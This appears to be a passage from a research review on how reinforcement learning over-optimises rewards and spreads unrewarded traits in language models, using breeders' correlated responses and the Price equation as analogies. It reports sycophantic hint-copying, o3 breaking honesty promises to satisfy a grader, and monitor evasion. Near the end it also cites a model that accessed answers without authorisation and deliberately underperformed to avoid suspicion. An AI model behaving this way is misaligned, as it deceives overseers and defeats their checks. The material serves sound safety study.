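Penalising individual unfamiliar answers is more selective. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, trained a small network to reproduce some of the reward model's internal calculations on typical answers. The network makes larger errors on unusual answers, so they subtracted a multiple of its error from the score. They trained the network only on GSM8K problems and tested the method on GSM8K and two other sets. The table shows the highest accuracy at any n, followed by the accuracy at n = 512.

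| Test | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% → 71.5% | 82.6% → 81.1% | 81.3% → 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% → 8.5% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 13.6% → 11.9% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3% → 1.7% | 18.5% → 11.0% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

The penalty reduced the decline on every test, but on the two harder tests, ignoring the reward model and choosing the most familiar answer worked best. The reward model, OASST, was the weakest in Huang and colleagues' comparison, so part of the benefit came from relying on it less. The penalty may also reject a good answer because it is unusual.

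### Several scorers

An ensemble combines the scores of several reward models. If their errors are independent, averaging the scores cancels much of the noise. For example, averaging four scorers with independent errors, each like the r = 0.5 scorer in the first table, raises the correlation from 0.5 to 0.76 and the expected target gain at n = 100 from 1.25 to 1.90. If half of each scorer's error variance is common to all four, the gain is only 1.48, and adding more such scorers cannot raise it above 1.59.

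Reward models often learn from similar data, so their errors are likely to overlap. Aouad and colleagues cite experiments by Thomas Coste's and Jacob Eisenstein's groups in which ensembles of reward models reduced over-optimisation, though Eisenstein's group found that they did not eliminate it. Ensembles also need more computation, since every answer needs several scores.

### Answers that a program can check

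The most reliable remedy is to replace the reward model with a direct check, such as running a program's tests or comparing a number with the known answer. If a model is right 5% of the time, a perfect checker finds a right answer in 40% of batches of 10 and over 99% of batches of 100. The failure rate shrinks exponentially with batch size. Yano and colleagues show that it can shrink much more slowly with an imperfect scorer, even one that favours right answers at every level.

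Sriraman and Block point out that no such check exists for most real tasks, such as conversation or creative writing. A check may also cover only part of the target, as when it tests the final number in a mathematics problem but not the reasoning. Huang and colleagues expect best-of-n to fall further behind their cautious method when graders judge whole proofs, but they have not yet tested this.

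## Unrewarded traits that spread during reinforcement learning

When a program rewards a model only for correct final answers, training can also change how the model writes and how it treats its users. Breeders call this kind of side effect a correlated response, as when selection for milk lowered the fertility of dairy cows. In both cases, a trait that nobody selected for changes because it is more common or less common among the animals or responses selected than among the rest.

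### The Price equation for a model in training

In 1970 George Price published an equation that splits any change in the average of a trait in a population into two parts. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) derives it for language models by treating each prompt-answer pair as a member of the population.

Let s be a pair's score for some trait, such as 1 if the answer is long and 0 if it is short. The trait's level, T, is the average of s over the answers the model gives. Let ω be the factor by which a training update multiplies the pair's probability. Probabilities add up to 1 before and after the update, so ω averages 1 over the answers the model gave before the update.

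The update may also change the score of the same pair, by an amount Δs. The new level is then the average of ω × (s + Δs) over the old answers, and subtracting the old level gives

change in T = (average of ω × s − average of s) + average of ω × Δs.

Because ω averages 1, the part in brackets is the covariance of ω and s. Therefore

change in T = Cov(ω, s) + average of ω × Δs.

The covariance is the selection term, and the rest is the transmission term.

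Suppose that 60% of a model's answers are right, and that half of the right answers and a quarter of the wrong ones are long, so 40% of all answers are long. If an update multiplies the probability of each right answer by 1.2 and of each wrong one by 0.7, the share of right answers rises to 72%. The share of long answers also rises, to 43%, although the reward was not based on length. This increase of 0.03 equals the covariance between the multiplier and whether an answer is long.

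The transmission term is zero if the same answer always gets the same score for the trait. This is true of any trait judged from the text alone, since a long answer is long whichever version of the model wrote it. It may not be true of traits measured inside the model, because an update can change how the model processes the same text. In the farmer's flock, the transmission term is large and negative. The chosen parents are 351 g heavier than average but their chicks are only 88 g heavier, so selection contributes 351 g and transmission takes away 263 g.

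In *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, Frank (2025) rewrites the covariance as a slope multiplied by the trait's variance, which makes the resemblance to the breeder's equation clear.

### Copying the user's hints

Soubki and colleagues began with an artificial model, a table of 512 prompts with 16 possible answers each. Every answer had a hidden quality that set its chance of a reward. Some answers also had a trait that tended to accompany high or low quality but had no effect on the reward. Over 2,000 updates, the trait spread when it accompanied high quality and declined when it accompanied low quality. The researchers call this "trait hitchhiking", using "hitchhiking" more broadly than geneticists do.

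Soubki and colleagues then trained a language model with half a billion parameters on multiple-choice arithmetic. A typical question was (36 + 22) × 6, with four possible answers. In all but one training condition, the prompt also contained a hint, such as a remark that another person had suggested D. The hints were right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the condition. The model earned a reward for the correct letter, whatever the hint said.

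The researchers measured sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they seem to want to hear. They gave each trained model 512 new questions twice, with a different wrong hint each time, and recorded how much more often it chose a wrong answer when the hint suggested it. Scores range from 0 for a model that ignores hints to 1 for one that always copies them.

Models whose training hints were right at least half the time ended up following almost every wrong hint. In the other conditions, changing the hint had almost no effect by the end of training. The sum of the selection terms over 100 updates was within 0.033 of the measured change in every condition.

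The likely reason is that copying earned more reward than the alternatives. Random guessing is right 25% of the time, and the model could write only 16 tokens (words or pieces of words), which left it little room to calculate. Copying a hint earns twice as much reward as guessing if the hint is right half the time, but no more if it is right 25% of the time. A model that could do the calculations would gain less from copying, so the result may not apply to more capable models on easy problems.

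In the artificial model, the trait only accompanied quality, but here copying itself earned rewards. The model learned this unwanted habit even though the reward was correct, because copying helped it score well on the training prompts.

### Features inside the model

Some traits may not show in the text. To track these, Soubki and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of features. They trained a 2-billion-parameter model for 20 updates on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rewarding only correct answers. Before training, they chose the five features whose activity correlated most positively with reward, the five that correlated most negatively, and five controls with almost no correlation. The strongest positive and negative correlations were 0.27 and −0.40.

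The researchers measured the features at a middle layer of the model and trained only the later layers, so the same text always produced the same scores and the transmission term was zero. Features with a positive correlation generally became more active and those with a negative one less active, while the controls mostly stayed near their starting levels. A side trait can plateau long before the rewarded one does. The features levelled off after about three to five updates, but accuracy on the training problems continued to improve.

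When the researchers trained every layer, the transmission term became important for some features. Its average size was 55% of the total change for the positively correlated features and 2% for the negatively correlated ones. One feature became less active even though training favoured answers in which it was more active. Fresh samples showed that selection raised its score by about 0.10 and transmission lowered it by about 0.15. The total change alone would have wrongly suggested that selection lowered the score.

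Developers can rarely freeze half a model just to take a measurement. If they train every layer, what a feature represents may also change, so Soubki and colleagues advise rechecking such measures during training.

### Why the equation is not a forecast

Researchers cannot calculate ω until they have the updated model, so the close agreement in these experiments does not show that the Price equation can predict side effects. For traits judged from the text, the equation would hold just as well for an update that damaged the model at random. Frank describes the equation as just a notation for change, and Soubki and colleagues call it an accounting mechanism. The agreement shows that they sampled enough answers. The more informative finding is that a feature's correlation with reward before training generally indicated which way the feature would move.

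Forecasting further ahead requires an assumption about how the covariance will change. Breeders assume that heritabilities and genetic correlations stay roughly constant, which works for a few generations. *Value Dynamics* made a similar assumption about its judge, and this was its main source of error.

Rare traits are especially hard to forecast. If a trait appears in one answer in 1,000 and each update multiplies its odds by 1.1, it will reach only 1% of answers after about 24 updates, but 50% after about 72. A developer who tests a few hundred answers early in training could easily miss it. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes this growth as a rich-get-richer process, in which the traits a model has before reinforcement learning strongly affect the ones it ends up with.

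Breeders can look up genetic correlations between traits, and some researchers are trying to compile the equivalent for models. *Quine can predict cross-propensity spillover* (megasilverfist, 2026) describes an experiment that trained a model to show more or less of each of 24 tendencies and measured the effect on all the others. Other people submitted predictions before seeing the results. The best predictions had a rank correlation of roughly 0.3 with the measured effects, where the highest possible score was about 0.85. That is better than chance but too weak to rely on. The experiment used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, so reinforcement learning may give a different pattern.

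### Models that aim at the grader

A model may also learn to think about the grader that scores its answers. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. A model can earn high rewards without being a reward-seeker, because it can learn good habits without any idea of a grader.

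Ordinary tests cannot identify a reward-seeking model, because it behaves well as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. Højmark and colleagues therefore used invented documents to train two copies of a model to hold opposite beliefs. One copy was trained to believe that the grader rewards finishing a task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other to believe the reverse. The difference in the copies' behaviour measures how far the model favours what the grader rewards over what the leadership prefers. The researchers did not state these preferences in the prompt because a capable model might disbelieve them or recognise a test.

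They applied the method to two stages of a training run for o3, a model that OpenAI released in 2025. The run had no safety training, so these versions were not the released product. The table shows how often each version broke an explicit promise of honesty in order to complete a programming task.

| Version of o3 | Told that the grader rewards completion | Told that the grader rewards honesty |
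|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The late version had broken its promise about 87% of the time before it saw any documents, so it was the belief that the grader rewards honesty that changed its behaviour.

Højmark and colleagues also used 14 programming tests with harmless choices of style, such as two ways of writing a loop. As training continued, the model increasingly preferred the grader's supposed style to that of users or developers. Its choices between two authorities other than the grader changed much less. OpenAI says one of these authorities was a fictional EU law, included as a control. The trend was stronger on some tests than on others and was observed in a single training run.

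In a different model, gpt-oss-120b, the average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 percentage points, compared with 86 points in versions that researchers had trained to cheat on tests. Rewarding one kind of cheating may therefore make a model more attentive to graders in general.

In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the o3 result by comparing versions of Olmo 3, an open model, from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no measurable increase in reward-seeking. Olmo 3 and o3 were trained differently, so this does not refute the o3 result, but it does show that reinforcement learning does not always produce such an increase.

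Researchers also disagree about what such behaviour means. In the discussion of *2025 era reward hacking*, one commenter argues that o3 probably wants to solve the task in certain programming contexts and would not seize control of its own reward if it could. The commenter still thinks reinforcement learning may push capable models part of the way towards pursuing whatever training favours.

### Does more varied training favour reward-seeking?

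Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) presents a framework, developed with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more common. One possible pressure is the variety of training environments, each of which is a type of task together with its grader. *Physics of RL* hypothesizes that reward-seeking becomes more likely as a developer adds environments.

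For example, suppose a developer can run 10,000 rounds of practice. With 10 environments, each gets 1,000 rounds, and the model has time to learn the methods that suit each one. With 1,000 environments, a method that works in only one gets just 10 rounds of practice, while a strategy that works everywhere can still benefit from all 10,000.

The hypothesis comes from a toy model, which sets no limit on the amount of training. In each environment, the model being trained answers either by reasoning about the grader or by using a skill specific to the task. It improves at whichever it uses more, and some of the improvement transfers to other environments. If reasoning about the grader gives an initial advantage and transfers at least as well as the specific skills, adding environments eventually makes it dominant. A lower initial probability of reward-seeking only raises the number of environments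 required.

The toy model's outcome depends on these assumptions. It treats the two kinds of skill as separate, although a model that reasons about its grader still has to do the task. Its author warns against taking the details too seriously and proposes testing them on small models in which researchers can set the advantage and measure the transfer. A commenter objects that arithmetic also works across environments, so varied environments should favour useful general skills as well. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that reward-seeking is only one of several motives that would earn equally high rewards. Redwood Research's *The behavioral selection model* says that the motive that emerges also depends on how likely each one was before training.

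The o3 results fit the hypothesis only loosely, because they track the amount of training without separating it from the variety of environments. Apollo Research reports verifying its framework on several training methods and models. However, a framework can accurately account for changes that have already happened, as the Price equation does, without showing that variety favours reward-seeking. A direct test would vary the number of environments while holding computing fixed, then measure reward-seeking.

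### Measuring and penalising a side trait

A dairy breeder who notices that fertility is falling can record it and give it a weight in the selection index. Developers can do much the same, and they also have to measure the trait first. Soubki and colleagues recommend measuring it throughout training, not only at the end.

*Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3* tracks how often a model writes that someone may be testing it, a habit that can make the model look safer than it is. The rate was about 1% in the first stage of training. It rose during supervised fine-tuning, fell sharply when the model trained on preferences between pairs of answers, and rose again during reinforcement learning. A single measurement at the end would not have shown which stages raised the rate.

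*PRICE-RL*, an algorithm for designing biological sequences, uses the balance between selection and transmission to warn that its score has become unreliable. In 16 runs with a deliberately poor score, the warning came an average of 18.6 rounds before an alarm based on the score's variance. We can't yet assume the warning would work as well for side traits in a large language model.

Once they can measure a trait, developers can penalise it. Soubki and colleagues suggest, but did not test, the formula

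new reward = task reward − λ × trait score,

which is a selection index with a negative weight on the trait. The hint experiment illustrates how hard it is to choose λ. Suppose that hints are right 75% of the time and that the developer subtracts λ from any answer that matches the hint. Copying then earns 0.75 − λ on average and random guessing earns 0.25 − 0.25λ, so copying stops paying once λ exceeds two thirds. But honest right answers that agree with a right hint lose the same amount. If λ exceeds 1, the model does better to give a wrong answer whenever the hint is right.

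Penalties can also slow progress on the task, as adding traits to a selection index does in cattle. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Koller, 2026) examines the strange, seemingly nonsensical language that some models develop in their written reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor. In Koller's experiments, this drift arose when reinforcement learning taught tasks that the base model could not already do. Koller proves that limiting the drift also limits the expected reward, though a developer might accept a small loss of reward to keep the reasoning readable.

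### When the penalty becomes another proxy

The score for a side trait is also a proxy, so Goodhart's law applies to it. Suppose that 10% of answers cheat and a monitor catches nine in ten of them. A penalty may eliminate the cheating that the monitor catches, but the cheating it misses, about 1% of all answers at first, still earns full reward. Further training can make this undetected cheating more common while the monitor flags almost no answers.

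Christiano and Wiblin (2026) report in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* that models penalised for cheating sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. Højmark and colleagues cite a case in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Unlike an infertile cow, which can't hide her condition from a breeder, a model can behave differently when it expects to be graded.

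The newest models cheat less in tests. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports results from Gray Swan, an AI security company, in which GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time and Claude Fable 5.2 4.1%, while models from several other developers cheated more than 10% of the time. Low rates are good for users, but they are weaker evidence that a model isn't a reward-seeker, because a reward-seeker that expected a penalty for cheating would also avoid it.

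### Making the trait stop paying

Another approach is to break the correlation between the trait and the reward. The hint experiment is direct evidence that this can work. The questions and the reward were the same in every condition, but copying did not spread when hints were right only 25% of the time. Developers don't have to score the trait in every answer, but they do have to know which feature of the training prompts links it to the reward. They have more freedom here than a breeder, who can't rearrange the genes that link milk yield to infertility.

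Adding tasks that don't reward copying hints removes the advantage of copying. Højmark and colleagues explain why the same approach may fail for reward-seeking. If developers change what the grader rewards, a competent reward-seeker changes its behaviour to match and still earns a high score. Training against its bad behaviour may only teach it what graders want in those situations.

Inoculation prompting tries to weaken the link between reward-seeking and higher reward by changing the training instructions so that they allow the behaviour the grader happens to reward. A model that simply follows instructions can then earn as much reward as a reward-seeker. Højmark and colleagues consider this a partial remedy, since the model may still generalise in unwanted ways.

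OpenAI has tried rewarding good traits directly, which resembles giving them a positive weight in a breeder's index. Its training scenarios tested, for example, whether a model admits uncertainty, accepts correction and applies the same standards to different people. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models*, the good behaviour spread well beyond the situations used in training. Such a favourable correlated response would let developers improve traits they had not measured. However, a reward-seeker would also display these traits whenever it expected a grader to reward them, so testing the remedy requires a method like Højmark and colleagues' use of opposing beliefs.
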